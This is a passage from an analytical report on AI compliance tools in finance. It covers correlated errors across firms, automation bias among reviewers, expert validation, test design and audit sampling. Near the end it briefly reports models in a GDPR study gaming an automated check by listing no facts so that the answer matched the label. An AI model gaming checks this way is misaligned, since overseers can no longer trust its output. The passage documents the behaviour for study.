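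### When many firms use the same tool

ISDA's shared code can make a misreading harder to spot because no firm's reports stand out. This can also happen when banks buy the same compliance tool.

Suppose ten banks each have a 10% chance of misreading a rule. If they interpret it independently, on average one gets it wrong, and its results will probably stand out. If all ten instead buy the same tool, which also has a 10% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 90% chance that every bank is right and a 10% chance that all ten are wrong with matching results. The average number of banks in error is still one, but comparing their results no longer reveals the error.

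A more accurate tool may well be worth this risk. If its chance of misreading the rule were 2%, the average number of banks in error would fall from one to 0.2. But any misreading would still affect all ten banks, so they would need another way to find it.

Buying from different vendors may help less than expected. Few companies can afford to develop leading models, so several vendors can build their products on the same base model, a general-purpose model adapted for a particular job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the resulting uniformity "monoculture". Products that share a base model may interpret ambiguous terms in the same way.

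Their argument is not about finance, but it is consistent with the agreement between models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study of split appeals. But two compliance tools built on the same model can still differ, because their vendors supply different legal texts and instructions and may have different experts check the output. It is therefore uncertain how much the errors of real compliance tools overlap.

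Firms can also share an error through a common source of data. Goldman Sachs failed to report 8.8 million trades because the shares involved were missing from an official list of reportable instruments that it used as one of its sources. Any firm that relied on the list alone would have left out the same shares, and comparing the reports of two such firms would not have revealed the omission.

Ruta Merkeviciute of the EBA told Insurance Journal that supervisors would monitor reliance on outside AI vendors, among other things. A bank can ask its vendor which base model the tool uses, so that it can compare the results with those of a tool built on a different model.

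### Correcting a central error once

Centralisation also has an advantage: a firm can correct a central error in one place. If the bank in the cash example discovers its mistake after a year, a programmer can restore the exception and run the new code on all 2.5 million stored payments to list the 50,000 missed violations. If analysts had made 50,000 scattered mistakes, someone would have to review all 2.5 million payments again. A vendor can also send the corrected code to every customer.

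A court can also sometimes rule on many cases at once. In the Robodebt case, the Federal Court of Australia declared that debts based solely on averaging, without other evidence of a steady income, were invalid. Nobody had to prove separately in each of the 433,000 cases that the method was unlawful.

A central error may also be easier to find when it produces false alerts or wrongful demands, because more people have to deal with the results and any one of them could notice it. This is much less plausible for missed violations. Goldman Sachs's merged trades came from central logic and affected millions of reports, yet the firm took more than eight years to notice.

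Correcting an error can be slow even after a firm discovers it. Goldman Sachs found the merged trades in early 2016, but the problem lasted until March 2017. A bank can rerun its check only if it kept the necessary facts, such as which payments were in cash. A vendor's update corrects future results, but each customer has to reopen its own past cases.

Repairing the harm to people can take longer still. The Australian government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million more under a settlement. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who choose an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

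## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A firm can correct a central error only after someone notices it. The staff who review the tool's output are the most likely to notice, but people tend to check less carefully when a tool is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what it failed to flag. Researchers first studied it in aviation, and the EU's AI Act now mentions it by name, as *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes.

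### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish commission errors from omission errors. A person makes a commission error by adopting wrong output without examining it, and an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose the share-sale check has lost its exception for court-enforced sales and wrongly reports one as a breach. An officer who sends the shareholder a warning without opening the court file makes a commission error. Now suppose the code counts calendar days instead of trading days, so the check passes a sale made after only 11 trading days. The sale never enters the officer's queue, and the officer makes an omission error by not looking for it.

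Commission errors can happen even when reviewers already have the contrary evidence. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a model's rent calculation to undisputed documents.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes how omission errors can arise when people search text or images for something, such as a mistake in an essay. Searching is tiring, and tired people may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Comparing a new rule with a bank's policies is a similar task. An analyst who starts from the tool's list of gaps may never read the clauses that the list leaves out.

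### Why people stop checking

The usual explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention between tasks. A busy officer cannot check everything closely, and a tool that has recently been right is an obvious thing to check less. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), the same review found that the problem affects experts as well as novices, and that training alone does not prevent it.

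Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. At the bank where Guo and colleagues tested their policy-comparison system, ComplianceNLP, analysts needed 47 minutes to process a regulatory update by hand. At that pace, a reviewer who redid every update in full and recognised every mistake would spend about 8 hours finding each one if one output in ten were wrong, and about 78 hours, or roughly two working weeks, if one in a hundred were. A more accurate tool therefore gives the reviewer less reason to keep checking, although the remaining mistakes may be just as serious.

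Time targets cause reviewers to miss problems even without a tool. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines a Californian court that rules on debt claims when the debtor does not respond. The court's staff may have as little as four minutes to check roughly a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 100 cases that the creditors had won. In 37, the creditor should have corrected the paperwork first. Another four asked for too much money, and four had defects so serious that the court should have refused judgment. A compliance department that sets similar targets should expect its reviewers to miss problems whether or not they trust the tool.

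The way a firm records decisions can also favour acceptance. An officer who agrees with the tool may only have to click a button, while one who disagrees has to write down a reason and perhaps defend it to a manager. At Guo and colleagues' bank, for example, the team logged analysts' disagreements with the system. Such a log helps developers find faults, but it also makes disagreement more visible than agreement. Officers also bear more of the blame for wrongly overriding the tool than for accepting a wrong result, which is partly the tool's fault.

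Even a little extra work seems to make reviewers less likely to correct wrong outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

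Finally, language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Lawyers Weekly's *Cognitive surrender* (2026) reports on three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved logic and reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. When the assistant gave a confident wrong answer, participants accepted it about 80% of the time. That rate probably doesn't apply to compliance officers, who have more reason to doubt a plausible answer because they know the subject and may be held responsible for the result.

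### How reviewers at one bank changed over four months

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on compliance staff. From October 2025 to January 2026, 12 analysts reviewed all of ComplianceNLP's outputs while the bank's manual process continued, and the analysts' behaviour changed a lot over that period.

| | Early in the trial | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without independent verification | 34% (weeks 1–2) | 12% (month 3) |
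| Fully re-verified | 78% (month 1) | 23% (month 4) |
| Overridden | 11.4% (month 1) | 6.1% (month 4) |
| Time per update | 22 minutes (month 1) | 12 minutes (month 4) |

To counter automation bias, the team required the system to display a confidence score with its outputs and had analysts do a weekly review of examples that contained planted errors. Acceptance without verification then fell by almost two-thirds.

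It is unclear what the 34% refers to. Guo and colleagues describe it as a share of analysts, but four of the 12 analysts would be 33%, and five would be 42%. The later figure of 12% doesn't correspond to a whole number of analysts either. Both figures may be shares of outputs or review sessions instead.

The first two rows are also hard to combine. The early figures add up to 112%, so they can't describe the same outputs over the same period. The later figures add up to only 35%, so if they describe similar outputs, analysts must have partly checked most of the rest. That could be sensible, since the remaining full checks were concentrated on severe findings and those involving several sets of rules.

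The fall in overrides is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the tool made fewer mistakes or that the analysts caught fewer of them. In this table, the numbers of wrong outputs are invented, but the overrides match the published rates. The table assumes that analysts never override a correct output.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Wrong | Overridden | Accepted by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
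| Month 1 | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Month 4, if the tool improved | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| Month 4, if reviewers became less careful | 120 | 61 | 59 |

Both versions of month 4 have the same override rate, but in the second the bank accepts about 20 times as many wrong outputs.

The system's reported precision, which rose from 88.2% to 92.4%, has the same weakness. It is the share of reported gaps that analysts confirmed, so an analyst who confirms a false alert without reading it raises the score.

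Some evidence suggests that the tool actually improved. The team retrained the model during the trial, and its estimated recall rose from 94.1% to 97.3%, based on gaps that the manual process found and the system missed. This estimate is better evidence than the override rate because it relies on people who looked for gaps themselves, but it would also rise if their search became less thorough. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the updates may have become easier or that the analysts may have adapted to the system.

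The planted errors could help explain why overrides fell, because the team knew where the errors were. If analysts caught as many in month 4 as in month 1, the fall would more likely have come from a better tool. Guo and colleagues do not report how many the analysts caught.

The trial had no control group of analysts who worked without the exercises and the confidence scores, so the decline in unverified acceptance may be due to either measure or to ordinary practice with a new system. The analysts also knew when they were using the system, which may have made them more careful than usual, and they all worked at one institution. The trial shows that reviewers' habits can change within weeks, but not whether the reviewers became better at catching mistakes.

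### Experiments with professionals and law students

Experiments can answer that question more directly because the researchers know the right answers. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates available. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, as the true percentage.

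In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), an expert followed wrong advice and changed a right answer to a wrong one, while in another 29, good advice led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

The chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert must be higher than 7%, because the denominator of that figure includes assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A person who estimates a borderline image twice can give estimates on different sides of the threshold without any advice.

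On average, the experts' estimates were more accurate with the AI than without it, but at the 25% threshold, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. A compliance tool could similarly improve most judgments slightly while misleading reviewers near a legal limit, and a firm that measured only average accuracy would not notice.

Rosbach and colleagues also limited the experts to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The experts made 19 harmful changes with the time limit and 19 without it, but their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

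In the closest experiment to compliance review, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to check debt cases against seven legal requirements, then gave half of them an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the case documents. With the assistant, average accuracy was 4.9 percentage points higher and students worked 26% faster. The counts in the following table come from the published recall rates. The table omits the seventh requirement because no case failed it.

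| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 81 | 87 |

The students with the assistant found more defects overall than those without it, but still missed 18 of 105. They found slightly fewer defects in addresses and balances, though differences of one or two cases could easily be chance. Part of the overall gain may come from speed, because the website marked as satisfied any requirement a student had not reached within ten minutes.

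These results are good evidence that a tool can help reviewers despite automation bias. They are weaker evidence about the bias itself, because they do not separate out the cases in which the assistant was wrong. The session also lasted only four hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that over-reliance may develop over weeks or months. They plan a year-long study at the court.

The kind of tool can affect which mistakes reach the finished work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students completed six legal tasks. Work done with a tool that retrieved legal sources contained fabricated material about as often as work done without AI. Students who used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, produced deeper analysis but introduced new fabrications. They could have removed these errors but did not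 always do so. Current models may fabricate less.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) tested whether human oversight filters out discriminatory advice. Banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow the recommendations whether or not the system's designers had made it fair. Reviewers can't filter out a fault they don't recognise, and discrimination may be hard to see in a single loan decision. A wrong interpretation may also be hard to see if it looks reasonable in each case.

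Auditors can also trust AI too little. In experiments reported by Gies College of Business (2026), auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists because it was based on AI-generated content. The researchers think the auditors were reacting defensively to a threat to their confidence in their own AI skills. The people auditors deal with may react differently. When an auditor's figure for the value of a patent came from an AI system rather than a person, financial managers at companies that used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to it, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. Trusting the AI more would do harm only if its figure was worse than the person's.

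### Why experts may be less vulnerable

Ziadeh and Knoche interpret the evidence more hopefully. In their survey, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Of the studies that found it, five used online workers, who are paid by the task and benefit from finishing quickly. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten rather than nine, so one of the counts must be wrong. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on familiar tasks.

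This suggests that some of the most alarming results come from people who had little reason to care. However, the survey compares only a few studies that differ in many ways, so it can't establish that expertise caused the difference. Wrong advice also changed some of the pathologists' correct answers, even though they were experts doing a routine task.

Compliance officers who review these tools sometimes work outside their expertise. An officer who has handled share sales for ten years will probably notice if the tool flags a court-enforced sale, but may have no experience of reading Python or checking whether a model split a regulation correctly. The officer is closer to a novice at those tasks, even though the job title suggests expertise.

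Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. People who form a view first and then consult the AI tend to use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. This is a problem for tools that interpret regulations, because their main selling point is that staff no longer have to start from the regulation itself.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

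An experiment by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, which Tan summarises, found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. This is surprising, since a reviewer who knows why the tool reached a result should be able to spot a bad reason.

Worledge and colleagues draw a useful distinction from this and later research. An explanation that only describes how a model reached its answer can make the answer more persuasive. An explanation helps more if it lets the reader verify the answer faster than they could work it out themselves. Here are two invented explanations for the same wrong result in the share-sale check:

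| Explanation | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The shareholder waited 15 days after the announcement, as the rule requires, so the sale complies." | Agree that 15 equals 15 |
| "The rule requires 15 days. The code counted calendar days, from 2 to 17 March. The exchange's definition of 'days' is in a separate article, linked here." | Open the definition, see that it means trading days and reject the result |

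The second explanation is longer, but it makes the mistake easy to find because it states the choice made in the code and points to the text that shows whether that choice is correct.

The assistant designed by Worledge and colleagues first selects quotations from the case file. A program then checks that each quotation appears in the file and discards any that don't. The model writes its recommendation only after this check. A reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page. The largest time savings mostly came on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching many pages.

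Accurate quotations do not guarantee an accurate conclusion. When Guo and colleagues switched off the program that checks their system's explanations against legal sources, the share of output that the sources supported fell from 94.2% to 86.7%, but the F1 score for detecting gaps fell only from 87.7 to 87.2. A reviewer who judged the verdicts by the quality of their explanations would therefore have trusted them more with the program on, although they were barely more accurate.

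Citations also do little to help reviewers catch omissions. If the tool never retrieved the article with the exception for court-enforced sales, its explanation can leave out the exception even though every quotation is genuine and relevant. The reviewer has to read beyond the citations to find it.

Some tools include a description of the model's training data and common failures. Ziadeh and Knoche found that such descriptions helped when people used data to make predictions, but often only added work when people could check the source text themselves. For a compliance team, the most useful description may be a short list of what the tool is known to handle poorly, such as implicit obligations or chains of cross-references, so that reviewers know where to look.

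A confidence score helps reviewers only if it is lower when the tool is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict while rating their confidence at 9 or more out of 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules from before an amendment. The scores in ComplianceNLP differ from these self-ratings and may be more reliable. But a high score on a wrong answer gives a hurried reviewer a reason to skip the check that would have found the mistake.

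### References that nobody looked up

A citation helps only if someone opens the source. In 2025 Deloitte, a large consultancy, refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. The firm had not removed them before delivering the report.

Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that in early cases where US courts penalised lawyers for citing authorities invented by AI, the lawyers repeatedly said they had not known AI could make things up, or had thought of it as similar to a legal database. Professional bodies have since told lawyers to understand a tool's limitations before using it for clients, which makes this excuse much weaker.

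These cases show that professional status is no substitute for checking, but they don't show how often review fails, because nobody publishes a list of the invented references that reviewers removed in time. An invented reference is one of the easier mistakes to find, since a reviewer only needs to search for the source and see that it doesn't exist. It is harder to notice that the tool has misrepresented a real article, because the search succeeds and the reviewer then has to understand the article. Tan makes the general point that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct, and the same is true of a signature on a compliance check.

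### Whether junior staff will lose the ability to check

A reviewer who knows that "days" in a rule means trading days probably learned it by reading the rulebook, perhaps after getting it wrong. If junior staff use a tool instead of reading the rules themselves, they may never learn such details, and the firm could eventually have no one who can tell when the tool is wrong.

The best measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The study compared results over time, so other changes during those months may have contributed. It also covered people who already had the skill, not beginners who never acquired it. Another study, of 666 people, found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. But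 the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike analysing things may use AI more.

Evidence from legal work points the other way, at least in the short run. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students. Those who used AI to summarise legal materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone wrote without AI. The researchers suggest that the AI gave these students a better foundation for the analysis.

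In the last stage, all the students revised their work with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. In compliance work, a plausible suggestion from the tool could similarly lead a senior officer to replace a correct reading with a worse one.

The Minnesota study covered a short sequence of tasks, so it did not measure the effects of relying on a tool for years. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* asserts that habitual delegation weakens legal reasoning, but this is a prediction that the paper does not test. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and, as a result, worsen their judgment. They have proposed two experiments to test this.

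The claim that junior compliance staff will lose the ability to check a rule is plausible but still conjecture, because none of this research follows them. The damage could take years to appear, because many of today's senior reviewers learned to read regulations before these tools existed and can still catch mistakes that their successors might miss. A firm could look for early signs by asking each year's junior staff to interpret a few unfamiliar provisions without the tool and comparing their answers with those of earlier recruits.

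## What expert validation before use can show

Since reviewers sometimes accept wrong outputs, it makes sense to remove a tool's misreadings before reviewers start using it. A thorough expert validation has five steps, shown here for the share-sale rule.

| Step | What people do | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the reading | A securities lawyer reads the regulation and decides that "days" means trading days | A qualified person supports this interpretation |
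| Write reference answers | The lawyer decides the right result for a set of sales | The firm has a standard that does not come from the tool |
| Test the code | A programmer runs the check on those sales | The code gives the expected results for those sales |
| Audit a sample | Experts examine randomly chosen checks or results | The error rate is probably below some limit |
| Sign off a version | A named officer approves one version of the check | Someone with authority accepted it on recorded evidence |

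Each step depends on the ones before it. If the lawyer approves the wrong reading, the reference answers will contain the same mistake, the code will pass its tests, and auditors who rely on those answers will find nothing wrong. The first step therefore deserves much of the experts' time.

### How often experts agree

One way to test a reading is to give the same text to two experts separately and see whether they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

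kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law read 1,015 pairs of a court passage and a legal article and judged whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They gave the same answer for 66.6% of the pairs. One said yes 50% of the time and the other 67%. By chance, both would say yes for 0.50 × 0.67 = 33.5% of the pairs and no for 0.50 × 0.33 = 16.5%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.33.

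Experts agreed much more on the financial datasets. For Compliance-to-Code, Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.866 on 180 compliance units. If chance agreement were 50%, that would mean the same answer about 93% of the time. Guo and colleagues had three compliance experts label the sentences used to test ComplianceNLP, and agreement depended on the task:

| Task | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Classifying a sentence as an obligation, permission, prohibition or recommendation | 0.89 |
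| Marking parties, deadlines and other details | 0.86 |
| Linking cross-references | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.84 |

The experts disagreed about cross-references mostly when the text did not cite a specific provision. Such references also account for 68% of the links missing from the system's map of provisions. The tool is therefore weak on the references experts are least sure about, and a firm should send provisions that contain them to its best lawyers.

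The 0.866 figure applies to the easier part of the law, because the dataset leaves out rules on which no expert opinion was available. Firms still have to obey those rules. The experts also started from a language model's suggestions, so if two of them corrected the same draft, some of their agreement may have come from that draft.

Even if experts agreed perfectly, a court or supervisor might still disagree with them. Guo and colleagues' experts used the same 12-page guidelines and practised on 50 sentences before they started. This preparation is sensible, but it teaches everyone the same conventions, including any that are wrong. An industry group can likewise agree on an interpretation that is wrong.

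Comparing a tool's output with a supervisor's actual decisions is a stronger test. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, used 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial supervisor. A language model translated the law and the facts of each case into logical formulas, and people compared the result with the case. The first version was right in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%).

However, all 87 cases ended in a penalty, so a program that always reported a breach would have matched every outcome. The method also has the model revise its formulas whenever they fail to produce the penalty. To learn about false alerts, a firm needs cases in which the supervisor examined the conduct and took no action, and supervisors rarely publish those.

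### Writing reference answers

A set of reference answers can test a tool only on the cases it includes, and the people who choose those cases may miss some. In *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026), three test engineers with three to five years' experience in finance wrote test cases for the rulebooks of six stock exchanges, including New York, Hong Kong and Tokyo. Their tests covered 87.3% of the business scenarios on average, missing about one in eight.

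Three language models, including GPT-5, covered 35.5% when asked to write the tests directly. A more structured system that Xue and colleagues built around the same models covered 86.5%, almost as much as the engineers. It also cut the total time from 5.7 hours to 2.5 hours, about one of which was expert review. This is a good use for a language model because an expert can reject a bad test case more quickly than they can invent a good one. But Xue and colleagues warn that their system may miss exceptional clauses, and they consider expert review necessary.

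The engineers specialized in testing rather than law, and the benchmark was a set of tests that financial firms already used. If those firms had all overlooked an exception, missing it would not have lowered anyone's score in the study.

Good test cases are easiest to choose for numerical limits. Testers use values just below the limit, at the limit and just above it. For the share-sale rule, that means sales 14, 15 and 16 trading days after the announcement. The lawyer should also include a court-enforced sale, a sale by an actual controller, and an ordinary sale that follows a court-enforced one. Each of these would expose a mistake that models make when translating the rule.

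### When the code and the tests share a misreading

Tests can miss a misreading of a rule if the person who wrote them misread the rule in the same way. Suppose a shareholder announces a sale on Monday, 2 March 2026, and the code counts calendar days instead of trading days. In this table, the code's author wrote the first set of expected results, and a lawyer who looked up the exchange's definition of "days" wrote the second.

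| First sale | Calendar days | Trading days | Code returns | Expected by the code's author | Expected by the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 14 | 10 | breach | breach | breach |
| 17 March | 15 | 11 | compliant | compliant | **breach** |
| 20 March | 18 | 14 | compliant | compliant | **breach** |
| 23 March | 21 | 15 | compliant | compliant | compliant |

The code passes all four of its author's tests. It fails two of the lawyer's, although both people tested the same dates.

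The original slip can be small, as in one of Xue and colleagues' examples. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a block trade as at least 10,000 shares, or a quantity with a market value of at least $200,000. Their system's version of the rule lists the $200,000 under "Price". If a programmer read that as the price per share, the code would reject a trade of 5,000 shares at $50 each, which qualifies because it is worth $250,000. A tester working from the same version would also expect the rejection.

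Language models make this problem worse when they write tests for code they can see. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models often repeated the faults of existing code in their tests. Fault detection was 14%, significantly lower than when the models wrote tests independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), 3.84% of the tests that models wrote for faulty code confirmed the fault, while 2.98% exposed it. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirmed the fault.

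Writing the expected results from the regulation before anyone sees the code helps, but it is not enough if a model writes them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that models caught more faults when they derived the expected results from a written description, but people still had to check those results. The paper also notes that a defect in the reference solution can make correct code look faulty or hide real faults.

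Programmers often report coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), higher coverage can go with better fault detection, but that evidence comes from tests that models generated from correct code. Coverage also doesn't reveal omissions. If the code leaves out the exemption for court-enforced sales, the tests can run every line without checking that exemption.

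*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) uses metamorphic testing, which needs no reference answers because it compares the results of related cases. For example, if a sale after 20 days' notice is compliant, the same sale after 25 days' notice should be too. Such comparisons can reveal faulty logic in a long tax calculation, even when nobody knows the right total. But code that wrongly counts calendar days would pass the notice test, because it still treats longer notice at least as favourably as shorter notice.

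A program can also generate test cases from the code. *CUTECat* (2024) produced 186,390 of them for the French housing-benefit rules in under seven hours of computing time. It can detect cases where the coded law gives no answer or two conflicting ones, but it cannot determine whether a single answer is legally right. A person checking every case for legal correctness would need about 3,100 hours at one minute per case.

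### What an audit sample can show

An audit gives a different kind of evidence, because it can put a limit on how often the tool is wrong. If auditors examine n randomly chosen items and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Li and colleagues had experts audit 68 randomly selected coding tasks against the source obligations, but they do not report how many errors the experts found. If the experts found none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/68), or about 4.3%. At that error rate, a random sample of 68 tasks would contain no errors only 5% of the time. If they found one error, the bound would be about 6.8%.

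Tighter limits take much larger samples. The last two rows use figures from Tan.

| Items examined without finding an error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 68 | 4.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A 1% bound on the error rate may still be too loose. A bank that checks 10,000 payments a day could stay just under that bound and get almost 100 wrong every day.

The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 68 supports a bound of 5.4% instead of 4.3%. If they share the tool's misreading, they will miss every error that misreading causes, however large the sample.

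The auditors' choice of tasks also matters. The 307 tasks in Compliance-to-Code are variations on 68 patterns of logic. If the variations were spread evenly across the patterns, a random audit of 68 tasks would have included only about 46 of the patterns. Such a sample is fine for estimating the error rate within the dataset, but it is weaker evidence about a new regulation with a different structure.

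Random samples often miss mistakes in rare exceptions. Suppose one in every 500 share sales is court-enforced. A random sample of 299 sales has a 55% chance of containing none of these, and the firm would need to sample about 1,500 sales for a 95% chance of including at least one. A lawyer could test the exemption for court-enforced sales in an afternoon with five well-chosen cases.

A random audit of the rules themselves can also miss rare but important errors. Only 2.1% of the relations in Compliance-to-Code, about 18 of 864, switch off another unit, but a mistake in one of them can reverse the final answer. A random sample of 68 relations has roughly a 23% chance of including none of them. A firm therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a separate set of targeted cases to check the exceptions. It should not combine the two results into one percentage, because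 the targeted cases are deliberately unusual.

### Why comments that cite the rule are not enough

Auditors can work faster if comments in the code link it to the regulation, as they did in over 92% of the programs that Li and colleagues' system generated. But a comment can cite the right provision above code that misapplies it:

```python
# Unit 1: announce the plan 15 days in advance
notice = (sale["first_sale"] - sale["announced"]).days
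```

The comment is accurate and helps a lawyer find the rule. It leaves out the fact that the code counts calendar days, so the lawyer has to know that `.days` does this in Python.

Li and colleagues' results show that traceable comments are weak evidence that code is correct. Their best fine-tuned model wrote code that passed all its tests on the first attempt only 55% of the time. If that figure and the traceability figure describe similar programs, at least 37% of the programs had traceable comments but did not pass all their tests. Experts nevertheless rated the fine-tuned system's explanations 4.5 out of 5.

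### What people found in the GDPR study

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, describe in detail what people found after automated checks had approved a model's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. The researchers used language models to turn its articles into coded rules, in five steps:

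1. A drafting model wrote a realistic scenario with a yes-or-no legal question, a coded rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of the relevant facts.
2. A conventional program applied the rule to the facts and calculated the answer.
3. Four other models each gave the sample a score from 0 to 100. They judged whether the scenario was realistic, whether the rule was well formed, whether the answer followed from the rule and the facts, and whether the rule captured the law.
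4. The drafting model revised its work until the average score was above 70.
5. People reviewed the samples that passed.

The automated stage was designed to catch malformed rules, irrelevant scenarios and answers that did not follow from the facts. One of the four models also checked for legal mistakes, but averaging the scores weakened that check. A sample that scored zero for legal accuracy and 95 on the other three measures would average just over 71 and pass.

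Of the 400 samples that passed, six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning chose the 120 clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed their work. Each annotator read different samples, so there is no kappa score to show how well they agreed. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report how many of the 120 were bad. The study is good evidence about the kinds of mistakes that get through, but not about how common they are. The full 400 probably contained more mistakes than the 120, because the annotators avoided ambiguous cases.

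The models did well when a right depended on a short list of explicit conditions. In one scenario, a customer of a fitness app asked to move her data to a competitor, and the company offered only screenshots or PDF summaries. The coded rule gave the correct result, that she had a right to the data whatever the company offered.

The bad cases often had valid, consistent code. These are four of them:

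| Scenario | What the model did | What the reviewers saw |
|---|---|---|
| An employer wants workers' medical details from an outside health provider | Applied the provider's medical exception to the employer's personnel department too | The exception covers health professionals, so the employer needs its own legal basis |
| An online pharmacy wants to send marketing emails | Listed the emails as necessary for a legitimate interest that the customer's rights did not outweigh | The customer had left the box for marketing unticked |
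| A company plans to tick the consent box for advertising in advance | Listed facts about the old design, in which the box was unticked | The question was about the new design, which is unlawful |
| A customer asks for a copy of her data | Made proof of identity a condition of having the right | The company may check her identity before it sends the data, but the right already exists |

All four mistakes favour the company. The first three could lead a compliance check to pass unlawful use of personal data, and the fourth could excuse a company that refused a valid request. Nguyen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate difficult problems, so the examples don't show that models' mistakes usually favour companies. But the researchers do say that the coded rules tended to be too permissive for certain kinds of law, including absolute rights and breaches that consist of failing to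 do something. Failing to make a required announcement before a share sale is a breach of this last kind.

A similar mistake to the health-data one could happen in finance. A tool could apply a regulated subsidiary's exemption to the parent company, which shares the same records. The code would run without errors, and its comments could cite the right article. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to check separately whether the exemption applies to each company.

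Some models also bypassed the process. The model that extracted facts sometimes listed none, so that the rule would return "no" and match the sample's label. An automated check that only compares the answer with the label would mark this as correct.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A formal proof can show that code obeys a stated rule in every permitted case, rather than only in the case a test covers. For the share-sale check, a proof could rule out the bug in which one court-enforced sale exempts every later sale, even in combinations that no tester would think to try.

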